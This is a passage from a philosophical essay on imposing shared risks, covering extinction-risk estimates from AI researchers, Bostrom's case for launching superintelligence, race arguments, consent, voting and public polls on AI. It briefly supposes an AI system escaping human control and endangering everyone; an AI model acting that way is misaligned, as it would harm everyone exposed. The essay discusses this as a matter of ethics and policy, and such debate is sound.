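The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which Nozick struggled with. He thinks other considerations can override this right when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

Driving fits this quite well. Each driver endangers the others, and each gains from living somewhere that people may drive. Hansson can therefore allow ordinary traffic without inventing a cut-off below which risks stop mattering. He can also explain what is wrong with the low road when only Lowfield's residents walk along it, because they bear a risk for the benefit of Harbourside's drivers and get nothing in return.

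Deciding what counts as one system is harder. The city could argue that Lowfield's walkers benefit overall because they also get cheap trams and clean water. But if everything a city does counts as a single system, nearly any risk will be allowed, because nearly everyone gains something from living in a city. If each act must instead benefit the people it endangers, an ambulance may not hurry, because the pedestrians in its path aren't the ones having a heart attack. A sensible middle course is to ask whether the benefit depends on the risk. Fast ambulances can't avoid putting pedestrians in some danger, but the city can run trams without putting anyone at risk of drowning.

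### Two ways to impose a 1 percent risk

In a world of 8.2 billion people, two policies could bring everyone the same benefit and give each person the same 1 percent chance of death. Under the first, each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. Under the second, everyone shares a single risk, so there is a 1 percent chance that everyone dies and a 99 percent chance that nobody does.

| | Independent risks | Shared gamble |
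|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Expected deaths | 82 million | 82 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 99 percent |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 1 percent |

With so many independent draws, luck nearly cancels out, and the first policy would almost certainly kill within 30,000 of 82 million people.

Several of the theories don't distinguish between these policies. A sum that counts only deaths comes to 82 million for each. A right against risks above a certain size treats them alike, as does an ex ante comparison based only on each person's chance of dying. Hansson's test gives the same answer for both because everyone shares the danger and the benefit equally.

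Comparing outcomes does distinguish the two policies, and it favours the shared gamble. Under the policy of independent risks, 82 million people will die, and each will have as strong an objection as anyone could have. Under the shared gamble, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody will die. The shared gamble would also probably cause less grief, because someone with a hundred close friends and relatives has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one of them to the independent risks.

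But if the shared gamble goes wrong, there will be no later generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 percent of people, because the survivors could rebuild and humanity might last for a very long time. Häggström cites a conservative estimate of 10^16 future people on Earth. A 1 percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of 100 trillion lives, more than a million times the figure of 82 million.

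Many people doubt that anyone can wrong a person who will never exist, and Häggström has come to see the far future as an impractical detour in arguments about AI. But the second policy, the shared gamble, is worse even for people alive now. A woman who dies under the first policy can expect most of her friends, her children and everything she worked on to outlive her. Under the second she loses those too, so her 1 percent risk is of a worse outcome. An ex ante contractualist can therefore distinguish the two policies, as long as people's prospects include what they care about besides staying alive.

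The shared gamble also gives people no chance to learn from its harm. After one round of independent risks, 8.1 billion survivors would know what the policy had done, and they could stop it, punish whoever was responsible and look after the orphans. After a failed round of the shared gamble, nobody would be left to do any of this, and after a successful round, nothing would seem wrong. If the world repeated the gamble every year, the cumulative chance of extinction would pass 50 percent in the sixty-ninth year, even though anyone still alive would never have seen it fail.

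So we have reason to be much more careful about a shared gamble than we would be if we counted only its expected deaths. That doesn't make the first policy acceptable, since a government that adopted it would knowingly kill 82 million people.

### A personal estimate above 10 percent

Some of the people who build frontier AI believe their work puts everyone's lives at risk. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's builders sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance as ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly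 on track" to get one. A colleague, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

A 10 percent chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1 percent a year, which is like taking the shared gamble every year for a decade. The expected number of deaths is 820 million. Even if Hubinger's figure is ten times too high, the world would still be taking the gamble once.

His figure is one person's judgment of something nobody can measure. VandeHei and Allen call the warnings impossible to validate, but think it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models. They also mention critics who suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. Those motives could explain a company's public statements, but they don't explain well why a man would give up his job or why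 an employee would say his employer has no plan. The people giving the warnings were worried about systems that improve themselves faster than people can follow, and none of them said that today's models are about to kill anyone.

A month later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a Politico podcast that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, Altman was talking about hacks, scams and other misuse. He thought that people would do far more good than harm with AI, and that preventing every misuse would mean denying most of them its benefits. He would accept "bounded risks" that people understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk".

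Altman's first point relies on expected-value reasoning, which doesn't show that the people who bear a risk also benefit from it. A pensioner who has never used a chatbot and loses her savings to an AI-written scam can reasonably ask how she benefited. Altman could answer that she gains from medical research that uses AI. On Hansson's view that might be enough, provided the research depends on making the scams possible. Altman's distinction between bounded and catastrophic risks is easier to defend, because it marks the main difference between the two policies. People can recover from bounded harms such as scams and learn from them.

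If Hubinger's estimate is anywhere near right, the risk falls clearly on the forbidden side of that line. But the line doesn't specify how small the chance of catastrophe has to be, and no powerful technology has a chance of exactly zero. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets his own limit, which he calls his Faust parameter, at 2 percent. He wouldn't halt AI development over a smaller chance of extinction, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying a limit like this to each new model separately. At 2 percent per release, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases, and several companies now release models every year.

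In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to make this trade. She cites polls in which 63 percent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. These figures are good evidence that most Americans would choose a different level of risk from the one the companies have chosen. They don't show what level would be right, and they leave out people outside the United States, who face the same danger.

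### An operation on everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, makes a case for accepting a high risk of it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. A superintelligence that worked as intended might cure disease and reverse ageing.

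His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he supposes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as x is below about 97 percent, but the threshold depends heavily on the benefit. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 33 percent.

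Few people would flip a coin to double their remaining years or die at once, even though they would lose nothing on average. Bostrom therefore adds a version in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. With a value from health economics research, the 97 percent in the simple calculation falls only to about 93 percent.

The more realistic choice is when to launch, since safety research can reduce the danger while people wait. In most of Bostrom's models the best delay is a few years at most, though it gets longer when the initial danger is high. If the danger is extreme and safety work achieves nothing, the best choice in the model is never to launch. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he often favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before using it widely. He also warns that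 a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less scrupulous developers or by requiring very intrusive enforcement.

The recommended delays depend on how many people die in the meantime. Bostrom's models assume that 1 in 40 people dies each year before the launch, which follows from treating the risk of death as constant over an average of 40 years. In a world of 8.2 billion that would be about 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or about 1 person in 130. The assumption therefore makes a short delay look more than three times as costly as it would be. Suppose that launching now carries a 10 percent risk. At the rate in the models, waiting a year would be worthwhile only if it brought the risk below about 7.7 percent. At the actual death rate, getting it to 9.3 percent would be enough. (The mismatch shrinks for longer delays, because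 the people now alive will be older.)

The surgery comparison also assumes a single patient. Bostrom recognises that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 1 percent chance of dying in the next ten years, so she could easily wait a decade for a safer operation, while a man with a year to live could not. A surgeon can operate on him alone, but launching superintelligence would impose risks on both of them, so his agreement would not be enough.

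In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper for never mentioning consent, for leaving out future generations, and for counting only how long and how well people live instead of asking what they want. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. That is a guess, and someone with a terminal illness might well answer differently, but Bostrom has no evidence that people would accept his trade-off either.

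Bostrom limits the paper to the interests of existing people and writes that it doesn't by itself imply any policy. Häggström thinks this lets him make a reckless case without having to answer for it. Whatever Bostrom's motives, the disclaimer is important to anyone who wants to use the 97 percent figure. That figure is the level of risk at which a launch stops raising life expectancy, not a level that anybody may impose. The same arithmetic would justify a plan that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people, chosen at random, and give the other three 1,400 years each, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Nearly everyone would call that plan mass murder, and a theory that allows it is wrong in the same way as the sum that opened the low road.

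### Going first because rivals are worse

Many people at the frontier companies accept that the danger is real and build anyway. Their usual defence is that somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do, so a careful developer should get there before a careless one. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. If we stop, our rivals will carry on.
2. Our rivals would build a more dangerous system than we would.
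3. If we stay ahead, we can use our lead to make the first superintelligence safer.
4. People may impose a smaller risk if that is the only way to prevent a larger one.
5. So we may keep building.

The fourth premise is quite plausible. If a careful company reduced everyone's chance of death from 20 percent to 10, each person would be better off, and it is hard to see who could reasonably reject the policy. The other premises are more doubtful. Suppose competition makes the careless company hurry, raising its risk from 20 percent to 30, and the careful company wins only half the time. The overall risk is then 20 percent, the same as if the careful company had stayed out of the race.

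In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander defended a version of this argument in reply to people who want worried employees to quit and raise the alarm. Under what he calls Plan C, the companies that care most about alignment build the largest lead they can. When AI is about to become truly dangerous, they pause and use the lead to work on safety, then release their system just before the less careful companies catch up.

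Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answers in *Contra Scott on SURA* with a principle he learned from Alexander's earlier essays. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Alexander used to recommend honest debate over force because debate favours whoever is right, whereas a punch works equally well for either side. Racing for power, like a punch, does not favour whoever is right. Buterin finds Plan C much more thoughtful in tone than the cruder view that America should simply dominate AI, but the instructions are the same. Under both, people who believe they are the good guys should build dangerous AI as fast as possible, before the bad guys do.

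This is a serious problem for the second premise. If three companies each estimate that their own system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and that each rival's has a 20 percent chance, the argument implies that all three should race. At least two of them must be wrong about being the safest, and none can tell from its own estimate whether it is one of them. A company that profits from staying in the race also has a strong reason to believe that its safety team is good.

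Alexander replied that racing isn't his first choice. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most careful companies second. That makes his position more reasonable, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. But Mowshowitz still holds that anyone building something that might kill everybody needs an extremely good reason to continue. A company can't use Alexander's argument to justify racing unless it has honestly tried for both kinds of pause.

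Companies also have an option between racing and quitting. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its research on making models more capable, move those researchers to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals don't follow. Such a pause would test the first premise, which companies otherwise have to assume. The company would lose some of its lead, and Irving admits that its leaders would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were responding. But companies already act on evidence at least as ambiguous when they assume that nobody else would stop.

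### Where the estimates come from

Each of these arguments depends on a probability, and nobody has a reliable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that decision theorists distinguish decisions under *risk*, where the probabilities are available, from decisions under *uncertainty*, where they are missing or incomplete. The two policies were decisions under risk, but releasing a new kind of AI is a decision under uncertainty, even when somebody attaches a percentage to it.

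Hansson makes the related point in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for non-experts, the chance that the experts are mistaken may be the largest part of the danger. Suppose engineers calculate that a system has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a disaster, but there is a 1 percent chance that they have misunderstood the system and the real figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what they calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

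The people who estimate a danger are often the people creating it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. As Häggström recounts, they concluded that this was very unlikely but that the complexity of the argument made further work "highly desirable". The physicists were right, but the people in charge went ahead with the test without knowing that for certain, and almost nobody else knew about the possible danger.

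Frontier AI developers now test their own models for dangerous abilities, and much of the other work on such risks comes from a small academic field that studies existential risk. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that one set of values has dominated this field. Its most influential writers think that the future could contain an enormous number of happy people with greatly enhanced minds and bodies, and that failing to reach such a future would be a catastrophe. Bostrom's original definition of existential catastrophe would cover both a nuclear war that killed everyone and a world where people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. Even among philosophers, fewer than a quarter in one survey accepted consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes this one.

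They grant that an unpopular view may be true, but they worry that a definition can introduce values into what looks like a measurement. If failing to develop superintelligence counts as a catastrophe, a permanent ban on it adds to "existential risk" even if nobody dies. Someone comparing two policies by their estimated existential risk might then choose the one more likely to kill her. Hubinger's estimate avoids this particular problem because he was talking about the death of all humans.

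Bostrom's work shows how much the values matter. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count as much as people alive now, even a very long delay in developing technology could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. In 2026 he counted only existing people and usually found that a few years' delay was enough. Most of the difference comes from whose lives he counted, so he could reach both conclusions without changing his mind about how dangerous AI is.

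Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how a catastrophe might happen separately from which futures would be good, to state their assumptions openly, and to give the public more say in the judgments. A panel of ordinary citizens could decide whether the calculation should include future generations and what chance of extinction is acceptable, even though it wouldn't know more than Hubinger about whether alignment will work.

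Until someone has better numbers, people will also disagree about who has to prove what. Häggström thinks developers should show convincingly that the danger is small before they release a system, and that so far they have failed to. Bostrom would answer that waiting for proof also does harm, because people go on dying of diseases that AI might cure. That is a reason to set a standard of proof that developers can meet, but not to shift the burden to the people who would be in danger, since they have neither the models to test nor the power to stop a release.

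## Consent to risks that nobody can opt out of

Nobody can opt out of the risk from an AI system that might kill everyone, which makes it different from the risks people accept for themselves. A guide may lead a mountaineer up a peak that kills one climber in fifty, provided she knows the odds and chooses to go. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery relies on the same idea, since surgeons operate on people who have agreed. There would be much less to argue about if everyone in danger from AI had also agreed to the risk.

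### Four kinds of consent

A patient gives a surgeon *actual consent* by saying or signing yes to a particular operation. A developer seeking actual consent to a shared 1 percent risk of extinction would have to ask 8.2 billion people, including toddlers and people in comas, and no company has tried to do this.

*Tacit consent* is consent that people give through their conduct rather than in words. If the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone objects to finishing early, silence means yes. In 1689 John Locke used the idea to explain why people who had never sworn loyalty to a government still had to obey it. He thought that even a traveller on its highways had tacitly consented to its laws. David Hume replied that one might as well say that a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep consents to its rules by staying, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

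The philosopher A. John Simmons later worked out when silence can count as consent. People have to know that someone is asking for their consent, have a reasonable chance to object, and be able to object easily and without serious consequences. The meeting satisfies these conditions, but a risk of extinction from AI does not, because nobody has asked for consent and objecting would not get anyone out of danger.

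Customers who pay for an AI service don't thereby consent to the risks of the developer's next system, though developers might argue that they do. For example, a tenant might pay $20 a month for a chatbot that helps with her letters. She has agreed to the terms of that service, and perhaps to the chance of some bad advice. She hasn't agreed to the next system, because she doesn't know what it will be able to do, and the developer won't know either until it has built and tested it. Cancelling her subscription wouldn't protect her, since a system that escaped human control would endanger everyone. Her neighbour, who has never used a chatbot, faces the same danger, and she can't agree to it for him. Her $20 helps to fund the next system, so she may be slightly responsible for it, but she hasn't agreed to the danger by helping to cause it.

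*Hypothetical consent* is the agreement people would give if asked under suitable conditions, such as being well informed and thinking clearly. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable, nobody may make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. His willingness to sell reflected only what he believed and wanted on Monday, and he never made a promise.

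Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when an unconscious patient needs an operation, but only because they can't ask him. If he wakes up and refuses, they have to stop, however sure they were that he would agree. The people AI puts in danger can be asked. Someone who says they would all accept the risk in return for a thousand years of life is describing what they have reason to accept, and may be right. Scanlon's contractualism and Estlund's acceptability requirement both judge a justification by what people could accept or reject, but a justification can pass that test without anyone having agreed to anything.

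Estlund thinks a refusal sometimes has no effect. In *Democratic Authority* he imagines a flight attendant who, after a plane crash, tells a passenger to help the injured. If it would be wrong for the passenger to reject her direction, Estlund argues, he is under her authority just as if he had accepted it. This might explain why a resident has to obey an evacuation order he never agreed to. It helps an AI developer much less, because the developer would have to show that it is wrong for people to refuse a 1 percent chance of their children dying.

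*Representative consent* comes from somebody with the right to agree for others, as when a parent signs for a child or a parliament ratifies a treaty. This kind suits a worldwide risk best, because a few hundred representatives can meet and argue, and eight billion people can't. But representatives need a mandate from the people they speak for and have to answer to them afterwards. A company's chief executive has no mandate from the public and doesn't have to answer to it.

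The American government has a mandate only from Americans, who are about 4 percent of the world's people, and it has barely used that mandate to decide whether to accept the risks of AI. In September 2026 the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. Austin points out that no legislature or public vote was involved. The same month, Amodei told CBS that elected governments might eventually exercise "some kind of joint governance" over the technology, though he thought this would take years. Lovely notes that Amodei also thinks very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027. If it does, people could be exposed to the risk before their governments have a chance to consent to it on their behalf.

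Companies have also consulted the public directly. Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked around 1,000 Americans to help rewrite the principles that guide Claude. Lovely objects that the company decides what to do with the answers, and that companies running such exercises ask people how they would adjust the machine but never whether it should exist. The participants had no way to refuse Claude, so taking part did not amount to consenting to it.

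### One refusal in a thousand

Suppose a town of 10,000 people decides to take actual consent seriously and to allow a shared risk only if everyone agrees. The residents are easy-going, and each one refuses with a probability of only 0.001. If they make up their minds independently, the chance that all of them agree is:

(1 − 0.001)^10,000 = (0.999)^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

The chance that everyone agrees is about 1 in 22,000, and on average ten people will refuse. In the flood city, with its 25,000 residents, the chance of unanimous agreement falls to about 1 in 73 billion. For an even chance that everyone in the world agrees, each person's probability of refusing would have to be below about 1 in 12 billion.

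Real people don't decide independently. If everyone in the town copied one trusted neighbour, the chance of unanimity would be 99.9 percent. But a large population nearly always includes a few people who will refuse almost anything, and a single refusal prevents unanimity.

Requiring everyone's consent therefore gives each person a veto, which would forbid nearly all shared risks, including those from airports, power stations and vaccination programmes. It would also forbid doing nothing, because without a wall the river would still threaten people, and some of them would certainly refuse to accept that. The city would break the rule whether it chose the high wall, the lower wall or no wall, since each would expose somebody to a danger she had not agreed to.

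A defender of the veto could answer that the risk of flooding comes from the river, not the council, so the council needs consent only when it acts. This makes the rule consistent, but it lets one Harbourside owner who likes his view leave 25,000 people without a wall. Residents who wanted the wall might refuse too, hoping their neighbours would pay them to agree. With AI, too, it isn't clear which choice should need unanimous support. One person could block the launch of superintelligence, but if prohibiting it also counts as an action, a man with a terminal illness could block the prohibition.

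The city could offer to pay objectors, such as the owner who would lose his view, and if the wall is worth building, there should be enough money to do so. This works for losses that people will accept money for. But nobody can compensate the victims of extinction afterwards, and many people would not accept any amount beforehand.

### Letting a vote stand in for consent

The usual solution is to replace each person's consent with a fair collective decision. Locke thought people consented once, to form a political community, and let the majority decide after that. Most later defenders of democracy, including Christiano, drop the original agreement and argue that the vote is fair in itself.

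On either view, a resident who votes against the wall and loses has not consented to it. But the vote gives her a reason to put up with the result, since she had an equal say and can campaign to reverse it.

In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5 percent voted no, a margin of some 30,000 votes out of more than 3 million, and the plant never opened. Those who had voted yes accepted the result. Eight years later a reactor that Austrians had never had a vote on exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive dust over Austria.

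A national vote leaves out foreigners, most obviously. If every American voted for a dangerous AI system, 96 percent of the world would still have no say. Some philosophers hold that everyone affected by a decision should help make it, but no institution could run an election for the whole world. The nearest substitute is a treaty between governments, many of which don't represent even their own people.

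A vote can also fail to protect people who have one. Lowfield has 80 percent of the votes, so if residents always vote with their district, Harbourside will lose every decision about the river, even if the city requires a three-quarters majority. Harbourside needs a limit on what any majority may do, such as a maximum chance of flooding for each district.

Children make up roughly three in ten of people alive today, and they can't vote. Their parents can vote with them in mind, but a parent's right to consent for a child covers risks taken for the child's good. A father may agree to an operation his daughter needs, but he may not enter her in a dangerous drug trial in the hope of curing himself. An early launch of superintelligence could put him in a similar position if he needs the medicine it develops sooner than she does.

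Future people can't vote either. In ordinary politics this matters less than it might, because they will be able to repeal our laws and remove what we built, but they would have no way to reverse an extinction.

### May a majority accept a chance of extinction?

If a worldwide referendum were possible, 60 percent of voters might support launching a system with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

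The majority's best argument is that it would share the danger. Lowfield can protect itself at Harbourside's expense by outvoting it, but these voters would be risking their own lives and their children's. They could add that waiting isn't safe either, since a pandemic or a nuclear war might come first, and that if 60 percent of people can't decide, the other 40 percent will decide for them.

But suppose Häggström's taxi is a bus, and 60 of its 100 passengers vote to jump the opening drawbridge to save five minutes. The other 40 can surely insist on getting off first. If they can't get off, the driver should wait. The 60 may risk their own lives, but being in the majority doesn't entitle them to risk the lives of the other 40.

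The size of the benefit matters, so supporters of the launch can fairly reply that a cure for ageing is worth far more than five minutes. But losing a vote is normally tolerable because the losers keep their rights and can try again, and even a large benefit doesn't restore those conditions. Constitutions often require more than a simple majority for changes that are hard to undo. In the United States, two-thirds of both houses of Congress normally have to propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states have to approve it. It would be odd to require less for a gamble that nobody could undo. Yet each increase in the threshold gives more power to people who prefer to wait, and a threshold of 100 percent would again give every person a veto.

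Whether a majority may impose a risk on everyone also depends largely on what would happen otherwise. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and the only defence would remove that danger but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. A majority may order the defence, because it makes everyone safer, including the people who voted against it. If there were no asteroid, and some people wanted to take the same 1 percent risk in exchange for longer lives or greater wealth, they would be adding to everyone's danger.

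It seems reasonable that a majority may choose the smaller of two dangers to everyone's survival, but may not add a substantial danger for benefits that many others think are not worth it. People will disagree about which dangers are substantial, and about the facts. Aaronson, who thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers, would probably say that we are closer to the asteroid case than it looks. This argument concerns what a majority could authorise, and no majority has yet voted on whether to take the risk.

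### What people tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that development will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Neither scientific agreement nor public support would be enough on its own to lift the ban.

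The petition's signatories have little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on October 22 that they included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 names that day. The number had passed 50,000 by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and it later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from another group's copy of the petition. That is only about one in 115,000 people worldwide. Because signatories choose themselves, the list is a poor basis for estimating how many people oppose superintelligence, though it is good evidence that opponents are varied.

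The Statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in". It leaves open which country's public has to agree, what share of it is enough, and who would measure that share. This vagueness probably made the Statement easier to sign, but it could also let a developer claim that a single favourable poll had met the condition.

The Institute published a poll of Americans with the Statement. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73 percent supported robust regulation, and only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the 95 percent includes anyone who had no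 opinion and anyone who would like rapid development with some rules.

Pollsters who aren't campaigning on the issue have found similar but less dramatic results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of American adults think AI is developing too quickly, about a quarter think the pace is right, and 8 percent think it is too slow. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, which is too small to explain the majority. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 54 percent of Republicans. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a lower share from another poll that month, in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

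Support for stopping AI depends on what else the pollster offers people. A *Wall Street Journal* poll, which Austin cited in October 2026, found that 63 percent favoured a pause and 57 percent favoured immediate federal regulation. The pause would also stop the construction of data centres, so someone could support it mainly to prevent building near her home.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, gave people four options. 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. These results are compatible with the *Journal* poll, since people who prefer a slowdown may still accept a pause if a slowdown isn't offered.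 But a government that had seen only one of the polls could easily misjudge what the public wanted.

Support for caution also weakens when the question mentions a drawback. In a Politico poll, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they were nevertheless split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down if the country might fall behind. People agree even less about who should be in charge. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development, but 28 percent wanted the technology industry to oversee it, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress.

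These polls show fairly clearly that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. But they don't amount to consent or refusal, even in the United States, because each person has to consent individually and pollsters ask only a sample. Even if all 2,140 adults in the AP-NORC poll had said yes to some risk, many other people might still refuse it. If one American adult in a thousand would refuse, that would be roughly 270,000 people, and a random sample of 2,140 adults would miss all of them about 12 percent of the time. People who answer a poll are also only reporting an opinion, which doesn't commit them to anything.

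A poll doesn't make a decision. Someone who tells a pollster she favours a pause hasn't settled how long it should last, which systems it should cover, who should enforce it, or what to do if China carries on. She also couldn't amend the pollster's options or hear the other side. A legislature has to deal with all of this before it can pass a law, and a citizens' assembly can at least discuss it.

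Polls are much better for testing other people's claims about the public. A developer who says that people would accept the risk if asked has to explain why the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These people might change their minds if they knew more, but the developer would have to give some evidence of that.

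### Technologies that nobody voted for

"No one voted for this," Lovely writes of the race to replace human labour with machines. A common reply is that nobody voted for the car, the telephone or the internet either. Most technologies arrive because some people make them and others want them, and countries that allow this are still democracies.

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley argues on principle against putting every new product to a vote. He distinguishes pluralist democracy, which lets people with very different values live together, from what he calls homogenizing democracy, in which the majority's values shape everything. If a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim votes on every new building, the Muslims will probably never get a mosque, even if they pay for the land themselves. Masley similarly thinks a product should be legal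 even if half the population hates it and only a quarter likes it. He rejects the claim that nobody is asking for AI, since about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day.

His argument amounts to something like this:

1. In a liberal democracy, the majority's dislike of a product is not a good enough reason to ban it.
2. Many people want to use AI products.
3. So companies may offer these products without winning a vote first, unless there is some objection to them besides dislike.

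This is a sound defence of the tenant's chatbot. Whether it also covers the developer's next system depends on what counts as an objection besides dislike. The Catholics in Masley's town might say they have one, because they believe the mosque will lead people to hell. A liberal state doesn't act on that belief, since only people who share the faith have any reason to accept it. The fear of extinction differs from an article of faith because people can examine the arguments for it without sharing a creed. Austin also notes that the companies building AI have themselves warned that it might lead to human extinction.

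Masley takes that fear seriously. He makes an exception for enormous risks, including existential ones, that citizens "never signed up for" and would stop if they could. He makes the same exception for AI that concentrates power in a few hands and for powerful weapons that anyone could easily obtain, which he compares with a neighbour's nuclear bomb. He thinks people may demand measures against such threats that he wouldn't consider for an ordinary technology. He and Lovely therefore agree that the public is entitled to a say in risks that everyone shares, but they could still disagree about which systems are dangerous enough to qualify. Masley thinks critics have exaggerated the harm that data centres do to their neighbours because they want to control something they dislike, and people could exaggerate the danger of a new model for the same reason.

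The history of the car also supports Lovely's argument more than it first appears to. Nobody voted on whether to invent the car, but legislatures later introduced driving licences, speed limits and seat belts. They could wait because each accident killed only a few people. A society that might not survive its first serious accident with a technology has to vote before that accident happens.

The tenant's chatbot and the system that might kill her are hard to separate in practice, because they come from the same company and the same data centres, and her subscription helps pay for both. A law that gave the public a say over the dangerous system without banning the chatbot would have to distinguish between them. The Statement draws the line at superintelligence, which would leave her free to keep getting help with her letters.

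## Sharing the benefits

Even if an AI system turns out to be safe, people will disagree about who should get the money it makes. South Koreans were having this argument at the end of 2026. Their country makes many of the chips that AI runs on, and a boom in chip sales had brought the government a great deal of extra tax. But *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reports that household income was only 0.8 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, and 2.1 percent lower after inflation. The boom didn't prevent that fall, though it may not have caused it.

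### Winners who could pay and winners who do

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test* if the winners gain enough to fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. They don't actually have to pay. Under the stricter *Pareto test*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, a change passes only if it makes nobody worse off.

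Suppose an AI system in the flood city earns its owners $100 million a year and costs other people $60 million, mostly in lost wages. The outcome depends on how much the owners pay the losers:

| Owners pay | Owners' gain | Other people's gain | Kaldor-Hicks test | Pareto test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | −$60 million | Pass | Fail |
| $60 million | $40 million | $0 | Pass | Pass |
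| $80 million | $20 million | $20 million | Pass | Pass |
| $100 million | $0 | $40 million | Pass | Pass |

The total gain is $40 million in every row, so the total doesn't show whether the other people lost their wages or made a profit. The Pareto test requires the owners to pay at least $60 million, but it doesn't determine how to divide the rest. Kaldor didn't think economists could settle such questions. Landlords lost money when Britain repealed its tariffs on imported grain, for example, and he thought that whether to compensate them was a political question.

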